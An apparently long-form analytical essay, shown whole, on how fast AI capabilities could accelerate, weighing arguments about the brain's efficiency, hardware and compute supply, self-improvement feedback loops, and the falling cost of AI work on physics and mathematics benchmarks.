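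Byrnes put the chance at 75% that a PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people or the AI had spent a few years improving the algorithm. By "human-level" he meant as good at science as von Neumann. The card can do 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was that an AI would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or about 3,600 of these cards, for a test that Byrnes considered much easier.

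Byrnes's conclusion also requires the card to have enough memory for everything the AI knows. He argues that a brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes. But if a mind needs one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, it would fill more than 4,000 cards.

A reply to Byrnes's post pointed out that graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so to imitate their signals directly, a card would have to fetch a separate number from memory for nearly every signal. The RTX 4090 can read about 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so 10<sup>14</sup> one-byte fetches per second would take a hundred cards. Programmers might avoid this by arranging the work to suit the chip, but nobody has shown that the brain's methods allow it.

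Yudkowsky's estimates were much lower. In 2008 he suspected that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. He later said that a superintelligence could probably fit such a mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes reports the objection that a 286 couldn't perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed, and adds that its 16 megabytes of memory would probably hold too little knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to general AI on a 1995 home computer, so his estimates were about what is possible in principle.

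The brain is good evidence that general intelligence can run efficiently, but much weaker evidence that anyone could quickly find equally efficient software, since evolution produced the brain only after an immense search.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and neural networks, also treats the brain as a guide but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of efficiency for what it does. If so, an AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little left to gain by rewriting itself.

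Part of the dispute is about physics. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. This limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At 20 watts and 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second, the brain uses 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per signal. Dividing this by half a million would leave only enough energy to erase about 130 bits. Cannell objects that a synapse multiplies and adds signals of varying strength, and says the minimum energy for this is orders of magnitude higher than for flipping a switch.

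Other users disputed Cannell's physics. Even if he is right, the limit applies to the energy used by each operation, and better software could reduce the number of operations. So his case also depends on a claim about software. He thinks all effective learning systems work in roughly the same way, by approximating the ideal method of updating beliefs on evidence. In his view, this method evolved several times and AI researchers rediscovered it, and once it has been found, ability depends mostly on the compute used in training. He estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations during 30 years of learning, and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10<sup>25</sup>. He therefore sees no sign of an enormous gap that clever programming could close.

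Cannell allowed for savings of perhaps a few orders of magnitude, though he thought researchers would need most of them to reach a powerful general AI. Any that remained could still matter a great deal, because Ord's identity implies that a hundredfold saving in running costs would multiply the AI workforce by a hundred.

In the discussion that followed, Cannell asked his critics to imagine a world where chips have stopped getting better, the brain wastes no operations, and training a general AI takes at least 10<sup>24</sup> operations, whatever anyone does to the hardware or software. He asked whether Yudkowsky's account would be right "in the slightest" in that world. The part about rewriting software would clearly fail, but several critics thought that machines could still outpace people.

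Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station could power 50 million brains at 20 watts each, as many minds as in Amodei's "country of geniuses". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, questioned whether energy was the constraint that mattered, since he believed it made up less than a tenth of the cost of compute. Another user had compared the brain to a bird, which may fly a mile on fewer calories than a jet but can't fly as fast or carry passengers.

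Critics also pointed to speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and cover all the time since Socrates in about 21 hours (he mistakenly said eight). But one step of human thinking may take a processor billions of cycles. Cannell added that a chip wastes most of its circuitry when it does one thing at a time, so efficient machines have to do many things in parallel, as the brain does. Amodei forecasts a far smaller speed-up, but even a tenfold one would fit a decade of thinking into a year.

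Cannell's best argument against a very fast takeoff was that training would take too long. He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. If a human-level AI takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and each further step up takes ten times as many, the next step would take 12 days even with every one of those chips, and the one after that would take nearly four months. The world has many more chips now, and some improvements need only a short period of extra training. The tenfold increase per step also assumes that training methods don't improve. Cannell's imaginary world rules out such improvement by definition, but whether it is possible in the real world is the question in dispute.

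The brain gives some reason to expect improvement. One of Cannell's readers noted that Einstein was far more productive in science than an average person, with no more computation. Cannell put the gap between the best programmers and ordinary ones at about tenfold, and attributed part of it to an early start and long periods of concentration. Byrnes couldn't explain why the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when he estimates it from brains than when he extrapolates from language models. The brain may therefore learn with much less computation, although comparisons between brains and chips are too rough to settle it.

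### Programs that stopped improving

By the time of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century, with poor results. Many had come to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall attributes this view to decades of learning programs that stopped improving at a disappointingly low level.

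The best-known cases are AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to find better rules. Some of the changes helped, and the improved rules produced a few more improvements, but then progress stopped. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge, which led him to start Cyc. Yudkowsky thought such programs stalled because they were much less capable than the people who wrote them and soon ran out of improvements they could find. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A compiler that makes programs run faster can be applied to itself. It might then run 50% faster, but it would still produce the same translations, so applying it to itself again would gain nothing.

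Hall set out the general case for the bootstrap fallacy before rejecting it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and humans may have a similar ceiling. A program that learns quickly also has to make strong assumptions about what it will find, and these limit what it can learn. Hall replied that if stalling were inevitable, evolution, which also searches by trial and error, should have stalled at single-celled life. He was most convinced by the argument that science has no obvious ceiling. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community eventually finds a way forward. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them.

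Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than many people imagined. This is close to Hanson's view of innovation. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming, now one of the strongest areas of AI, was then one of the weakest. The early failures show that a weak program can stall, but they are weak evidence about programs that can do the work of the people who build them.

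### How far efficiency could rise

Even a very capable AI would eventually run out of ways to make itself more efficient. According to *Why AI may not foom*, a program already 25% as efficient as possible can double its efficiency only twice. The essay also says that the biggest gains usually come from choosing the right general method, and that later adjustments help less and less. How serious an obstacle this is depends on how far today's software is from maximum efficiency.

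Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate this distance in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. For training, they assumed that the brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed from the growth between earlier models that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be 100,000 times as efficient.

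They then argued that software could do better than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they learn from is poor. The brain also has to meet biological constraints, and evolution produced it by blind search. Davidson estimated that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is therefore 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13, so the same training could in principle take ten trillion times less compute.

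These numbers come from a self-described rough research note and are themselves rough. The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the starting point. With GPT-4 and Cannell's figure of 10<sup>25</sup>, the gap between machine and brain would be one order of magnitude instead of five. If GPT-6 can do things that no person can, its operations may also have been more useful than the brain's. The remaining 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are based mostly on judgement.

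Taken literally, the midpoint implies that a single RTX 4090 could train a model equal to the imagined GPT-6 in two minutes. At the top of the range, training would take 10<sup>12</sup> operations. If Byrnes is right that a human mind holds up to 100 billion bits of learned information, that is only about ten operations per bit, which seems too few for a system that has to work out what is worth learning. The bottom of the range, where the card would train for two weeks, is easier to believe.

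The estimate also covers only training a model, not running it. Still, nine orders of magnitude would allow 30 doublings of efficiency. Three orders of magnitude, a generous reading of Cannell's "few", would allow ten, and on his view researchers would use up most of those before they had a general AI that could look for more.

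## The view that chips, power and money set the pace

The third view is that the supply of chips, electricity and money determines how fast AI advances. Better software lets each chip do more work, but someone still has to make the chips, power them and pay for them. Most people who hold this view think general AI is possible and expect it to arrive gradually. But Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that physical limits will prevent general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He counts physical work as part of general intelligence and thinks the data for training robots will stay too expensive to collect, but most of his argument concerns chips.

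### The end of easy hardware gains

Dettmers starts by noting that a computer has to fetch numbers before it can combine them. With smaller transistors, combining numbers takes very little time and energy, but fetching them takes more the further they travel. A processor has a little memory right beside it and larger memories further away, which are slower even though they use the same technology. Designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. Dettmers says they could easily build a chip that does 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, but it would be useless because its memory couldn't keep up.

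AI runs largely on graphics processors, or GPUs. Dettmers claims that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once. One was using fewer bits for each number. Engineers went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and each halving lets a chip handle about twice as many numbers at a time. Only two more halvings are possible, because the second would leave a single bit. Dettmers, who is known for his research on this technique, believes that any further change would either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory. He also expected improvements in how data centres connect their chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

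He combines this with a rule he applies to every field, "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose each step up in AI takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop getting cheaper after a $1 billion step, the next step costs $10 billion and the one after that costs $100 billion. In December 2025 Dettmers expected this kind of growth to last one or two more years.

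The same rule would apply to a machine that did AI research. Dettmers thinks it could fill gaps in what people have tried but couldn't improve neural network design much, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. He also thinks it couldn't speed up the development and manufacture of better memory chips.

This is the "intelligence fizzle" argument with a claim about hardware added. The rule has some support in AI, since each equal reduction in a language model's errors takes many times more training compute than the last. But that relationship describes enlarging models without improving methods. Dettmers claims that better methods will also bring smaller and smaller gains, relying mainly on an analogy with particle physics, where experiments cost billions and have recently settled little.

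His own work provides some evidence against this claim. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes a small language model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software. He found that it often miscopied the names of functions. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7%, and completing its unfinished commands raised it to 14%. Further fixes brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored at the time. None of this required better chips. His team later built a competitive coding agent, starting with only 32 GPUs. But the agent learned from examples that a larger model had produced, so this progress depended partly on someone else's more expensive work.

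### Capacity that chips already have

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who also works for the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises the reply, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing power, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering questions. Fu concluded that better software could get far more out of existing hardware.

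These figures also limit the possible gain. A training run at 20% of capacity can become at most five times as fast on the same chips, a little over two doublings. A model that runs at 5% could become up to 20 times as fast, a little over four. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI that works on methods with such limited room for improvement to produce temporary "growth spurts". Much of the capacity goes unused because processors are waiting for data from memory, the problem Dettmers describes. Programmers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work better, but they are unlikely to eliminate it.

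Other savings can be combined with this one. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing the model, its software and the chip together can multiply a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take nearly seven doublings, and Patel's figure illustrates what is possible rather than reporting a measurement.

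Fu also called existing models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained them on older hardware and the largest new clusters were not yet in use. This was a good reason to doubt that AI had reached a plateau in 2025. Third, he said AI could already help write kernels, the small programs that directly control a GPU's work. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he described kernels as the "final boss" for coding agents and said the agents had crossed the threshold even there. So AI can already help recover some wasted chip capacity. On the same programme, Dettmers didn't dispute that agents are useful, and he advised people to use them or be left behind.

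### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

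The largest sites have grown faster than the total. In August 2024 the biggest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* still listed it as the largest in November. The biggest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. The largest site's computing power would then have doubled about every ten months after Colossus 2, compared with every seven months since 2024.

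These records are also rough evidence that hardware has kept improving. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, but its electrical power has doubled only every ten months, so computing power per watt must have risen by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply a similar gain, with the power capacity of its data centres tripling in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Dettmers could reply that he was talking about performance per dollar, and that some of the gain came from features engineers can't add again. Still, data centres were getting much more computation from each watt several years after the date he gives for the peak.

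Even so, the leading developers can't keep growing at their recent rate for long. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as chip sales are growing now. Developers can make up part of the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would rise from 10–15% to 100% in four to five years. Other developers want those chips too, so OpenAI would reach its limit sooner.

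Money sets a similar limit. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. At that price per H100, Hyperion would cost $185 billion.

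So far, investors have been willing to pay. Investment in data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its share before the AI boom. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and that they would then have to draw on savings or outside finance. But Epoch studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

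Electricity may not be the immediate obstacle either. The largest sites use as much of it as a small city, but Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?*, argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 was held back by shortages of high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked on top of each other) and of capacity for packaging memory and processors together. As a doctoral student, Dettmers had written that stacked memory was so hard to manufacture that it was barely worth producing. It has proved hard to make, as he said, but worth producing, since the leading AI chips now depend on it.

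### A gradual takeoff

If supply grows steadily, AI might transform the world without a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is somewhat worse and more expensive. People will use it because it will still be valuable, so the economy will already be growing faster when the better system arrives. That system will have to compete with a world full of AIs nearly as good, rather than with unaided humans as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

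Christiano expressed this as a prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Even a takeoff that is "slow" by his definition could therefore bring faster growth than any in economic history.

He also answered Yudkowsky's comparison of humans and chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it favoured could produce a large jump in that ability. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so a sudden jump in usefulness is less likely. This is a good reply for abilities that developers can measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities they don't know how to test.

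Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual view into a mathematical model in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The model assumes that an AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it. It calculates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and increases the money available to buy more chips.

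In a simplified version of the calculation, full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and going from 20% to full automation takes about 3.4 years. Help from AI would shorten this, while slower growth in chips or spending would lengthen it. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

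Several of these assumptions have held up. Useful but limited systems came first, revenue from them helped pay for the next ones, and training compute kept growing quickly. The leading systems came from companies with enormous data centres, not from a small team that needed little hardware.

Other assumptions look worse. Davidson's central guess was that full automation would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations of training with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Even if better algorithms make each operation worth 700 of those in 2020, as the GPT-2 comparison suggests, that run was about three million times too small for full automation. If 20% automation takes 10,000 times less training, as in the example, the run was still nearly 300 times too small for that. Yet AI already writes difficult software and contributes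 to mathematical research. This suggests the guess was too high, though nobody has measured what share of all cognitive work AI could do, and developers don't disclose the size of every training run.

So far, the broader economy has not sped up along with the leading AI as Christiano expected. AI spending contributes visibly to US investment, but world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. Research has changed much faster. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. It also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month.

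Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible explanation by distinguishing "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, so AI may get very good at making them while remaining unreliable at much other work. AI research could then speed up long before the rest of the economy. Christiano's prediction could still come true, but people might see little warning of rapid AI progress in economic growth.

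### Loops through chips and money

Limited hardware slows AI down only as long as AI can't do much to increase the supply. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore adds two loops to the software loop. In the first, AI does chip companies' research and designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the second, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories that make them and the mines that supply the materials. Forethought's rough estimates for each follow.

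| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

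Progress in a loop accelerates if doubling what goes in more than doubles what comes out. The production loop should come close to this almost automatically, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better designs would add to that. For chip technology, Forethought relies on history, in which each doubling of all the resources spent on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar can buy. Doubling the AI would double only the thinking, not the laboratories, so the return would be lower. The estimates leave out regulation and conflict, either of which could stop a factory from being built.

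Dettmers would reject the middle row because he thinks chips have almost no room left to improve. Forethought thinks chips could become about 100 times better with the present kind of technology, and that a million-fold gain would require approaching Landauer's limit. Computation per watt has recently improved by about 40% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years. The next few generations of chips should therefore show whether progress is stopping as soon as Dettmers expects.

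In the economic loop, better AI earns more money, which developers spend on more chips to improve the AI further. The AI doesn't have to design or build anything. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies. The loop works less well for the industry as a whole. One company can outbid another for chips, but if all of them have more to spend and the factories are full, much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

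To see whether such loops can sustain themselves, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much further improvement an initial improvement produces in one pass through each loop. Suppose a 1% rise in AI's ability raises revenue by 1%, spending on training chips rises in proportion, and 1% more training compute raises ability by 0.3%. The loop then has a strength of 0.3, and by itself its growth would keep slowing. But the strengths of separate loops add up. If the software loop contributes 0.5 and extra chips for research another 0.3, the total is 1.1, and any total above 1 means progress accelerates without further outside push. The strengths of the research loops already allow for new ideas getting harder to find.

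These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. But the example shows that a software loop too weak to cause explosive growth by itself could still contribute to it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach the same conclusion with a more general model. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and automate just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means growth would become extremely fast until it reached some limit the model leaves out.

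Loops through hardware take longer, however strong they are. A developer can train a new model in a few months, but a data centre takes up to two years to build, and a chip factory takes longer. If each cycle doubled AI's effective compute, a three-month loop would multiply it by 256 in two years, while a two-year loop would only double it. Hardware loops will probably also start later. Chip engineers learn much of their craft from one another and test their ideas on physical equipment, so AI has less data to learn from than it does in software. Robots that can run a whole supply chain are even further off.

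In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough to accelerate progress until robots also take over production. Progress would then start at about its 2020–2024 pace, while factories were built at roughly the usual speed. Because the physical limits are distant, progress could eventually speed up until AI's effective compute doubled within months.

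## What machine work costs beside human work

The second step of the critics' argument was that machine thought costs more than human thought, and the LessWrong estimate from the early 2010s put the hardware for one human-level mind at almost $70 million. Anyone can now check the claim against real prices, because companies sell machine work to the public by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

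### Research calculations

The best comparison with skilled human work comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 unpublished research problems from specialists to five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and can write and run programs. Without AI, one of the world's experts in the field could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. One problem was to take the equations from a paper on black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, rework them for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. The agents got no hints, and each answer was a number or expression that would be very hard to guess.

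| Agent | Solved, out of 50 | Cost of all 50 | Cost per solved problem | Tokens written per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 | 194,000 |

The costs are list prices for the tokens each agent used. OpenAI's Astra averaged $2.33 a problem. At $50 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $400, about 170 times as much. AI companies may be selling below cost, since investors have covered large losses. But even if Astra's true cost were 20 times its price, each problem would cost less than an hour of the expert's time.

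The problems require little originality. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known methods. They also ran each agent only once and graded only the final answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, also graded the steps, on a different set of physics problems, and got lower scores. Five models fully solved 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive published results. On problems that changed a theory's assumptions and asked what followed, scores ranged from 19% to 74%. Access to tools helped four of the five models, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained, so some correct final answers may rest on bad reasoning. Still, progress has been fast. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), the models of early 2025 couldn't solve most research-level problems.

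### What the results imply about search

No agent could have solved these problems by exhaustive search on any budget, because a solution with 100 steps and two options at each step is one of about 10<sup>30</sup> possible paths. Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, about as long as two or three book chapters. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much and solved little more than half of the problems. The better agent therefore seems to have searched less, although a larger model does more computation for each token.

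The agents can narrow the search because they have extensive knowledge. Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, though many of them depended on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

Some of the expensive search took place during training, but the developer can spread that cost over all the work the model does. If a model saves $400 each time it does a day of expert work, about ten million such tasks would cover Anthropic's estimated training bill for 2025.

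Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved several important ones, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

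The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems, and a fair cost estimate has to include the attempts on the other 91%. If each attempt used $1,000 of computing, hundreds of times what Astra used on a physics problem, the whole project would have cost $4 million, or just under $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A research mathematician earns that much in a month or two.

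In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

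This is better evidence of ability than of low cost, since an expert guided the work and Anthropic could afford to spend heavily on such a famous problem. But it is also evidence against the exhaustive-search view. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so Claude could not have tried them all on any budget and must have had some way of choosing promising steps.

So general reasoning doesn't need exhaustive search, at least in physics and mathematics. The critics' claim that each step up in difficulty takes many times more computation than the last is harder to test this way. It could still be true even if machines need little computation for the problems they can already solve.

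### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

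Across the five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall over a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the prices of electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing had never fallen so fast.

Part of this fall in price comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would leave a factor of almost nine for software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Margins may matter most early on. When AI first reaches a score, the price of reaching it falls by 66% a quarter, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

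Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. It compared prices per token, without counting how many tokens each model needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3-fold on another.

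Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Across 3,208 models, posted prices adjusted for ability roughly halved each year. The results probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, including models that few careful buyers would still choose. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly rate changed by two-thirds.

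Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. People who always buy the newest models may therefore save nothing, even though last year's level of ability now costs far less than it did.

### Costs at the frontier

Ord's essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* is about the second kind of buyer. It starts from the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Opus 4.1 it was two hours. Ord takes the cost of running the model on a task of that length and divides it by two, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a person's pay.

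When time horizons double, the hourly rate halves if the cost of a task stays the same, but doubles if that cost quadruples. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly rates at the frontier were rising exponentially. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed a puzzle that an early version of OpenAI's o3 could solve only with a great deal of computation. He thought a person would have solved it for less than $5 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

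One critic used METR's data to compare the cost of running each model on a task with the cost of hiring a person to do it. The ratio of model cost to human cost hadn't risen from one frontier model to the next, and among the tasks that models completed, it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. When the critic capped each model's cost at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

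If longer time horizons had depended on spending more and more per hour, that limit should have slowed the trend a lot. The critic's argument is therefore stronger, at least for the software tasks that make up most of METR's data. The physics results are also consistent with it. The limit for a $400 day of expert work would be $12.50, and Astra's work cost less than a fifth of that.

Epoch AI also replied to Ord. It accepts that the cost of using a new model can be significant at first, but doubts that this lasts, because the price of a given ability falls so quickly. Suppose AI can first do a researcher's day of work for $4,000, when a person would charge $400. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same work will then cost about $310. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, which Roodman and Bye found for older abilities, it will cost about $180 after two years.

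The initial price of a new AI ability matters more to a developer pursuing self-improvement than to most buyers, because a developer that wants to stay ahead can't wait two years for the price to fall. But the work of an AI researcher may stay about equally difficult for a while. If so, the price of that work would start to fall as soon as AI could do it.

### From chips to workers

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how large a workforce could run on the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, given the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once, then converted the agents' hours into working weeks. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Running the best models, these chips could supply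 as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could supply as many as 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The number of agents a chip can run is hard to measure because agents do much more than produce text at a steady rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of real coding agents to find how many a system can run at once before their responses become too slow. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed.

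Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined this measure with data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore support about 77% more agents than a year earlier. This partly answers Dettmers's worry that memory limits what chips can do, since newer chips also have better memory and connections.

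The following example starts from Li and Bye's lower estimate and shows how quickly a few assumptions reduce it.

1. The chips run 33 million agents at once.
2. Multiplying by 4.2 gives the working hours of 140 million people.
3. One developer has a tenth of the chips, which is enough for 14 million.
4. It assigns a tenth of its share to AI research, which is enough for 1.4 million.
5. If an hour of an agent's work is worth a tenth of an hour of a skilled researcher's, the result is equivalent to 140,000 researchers.

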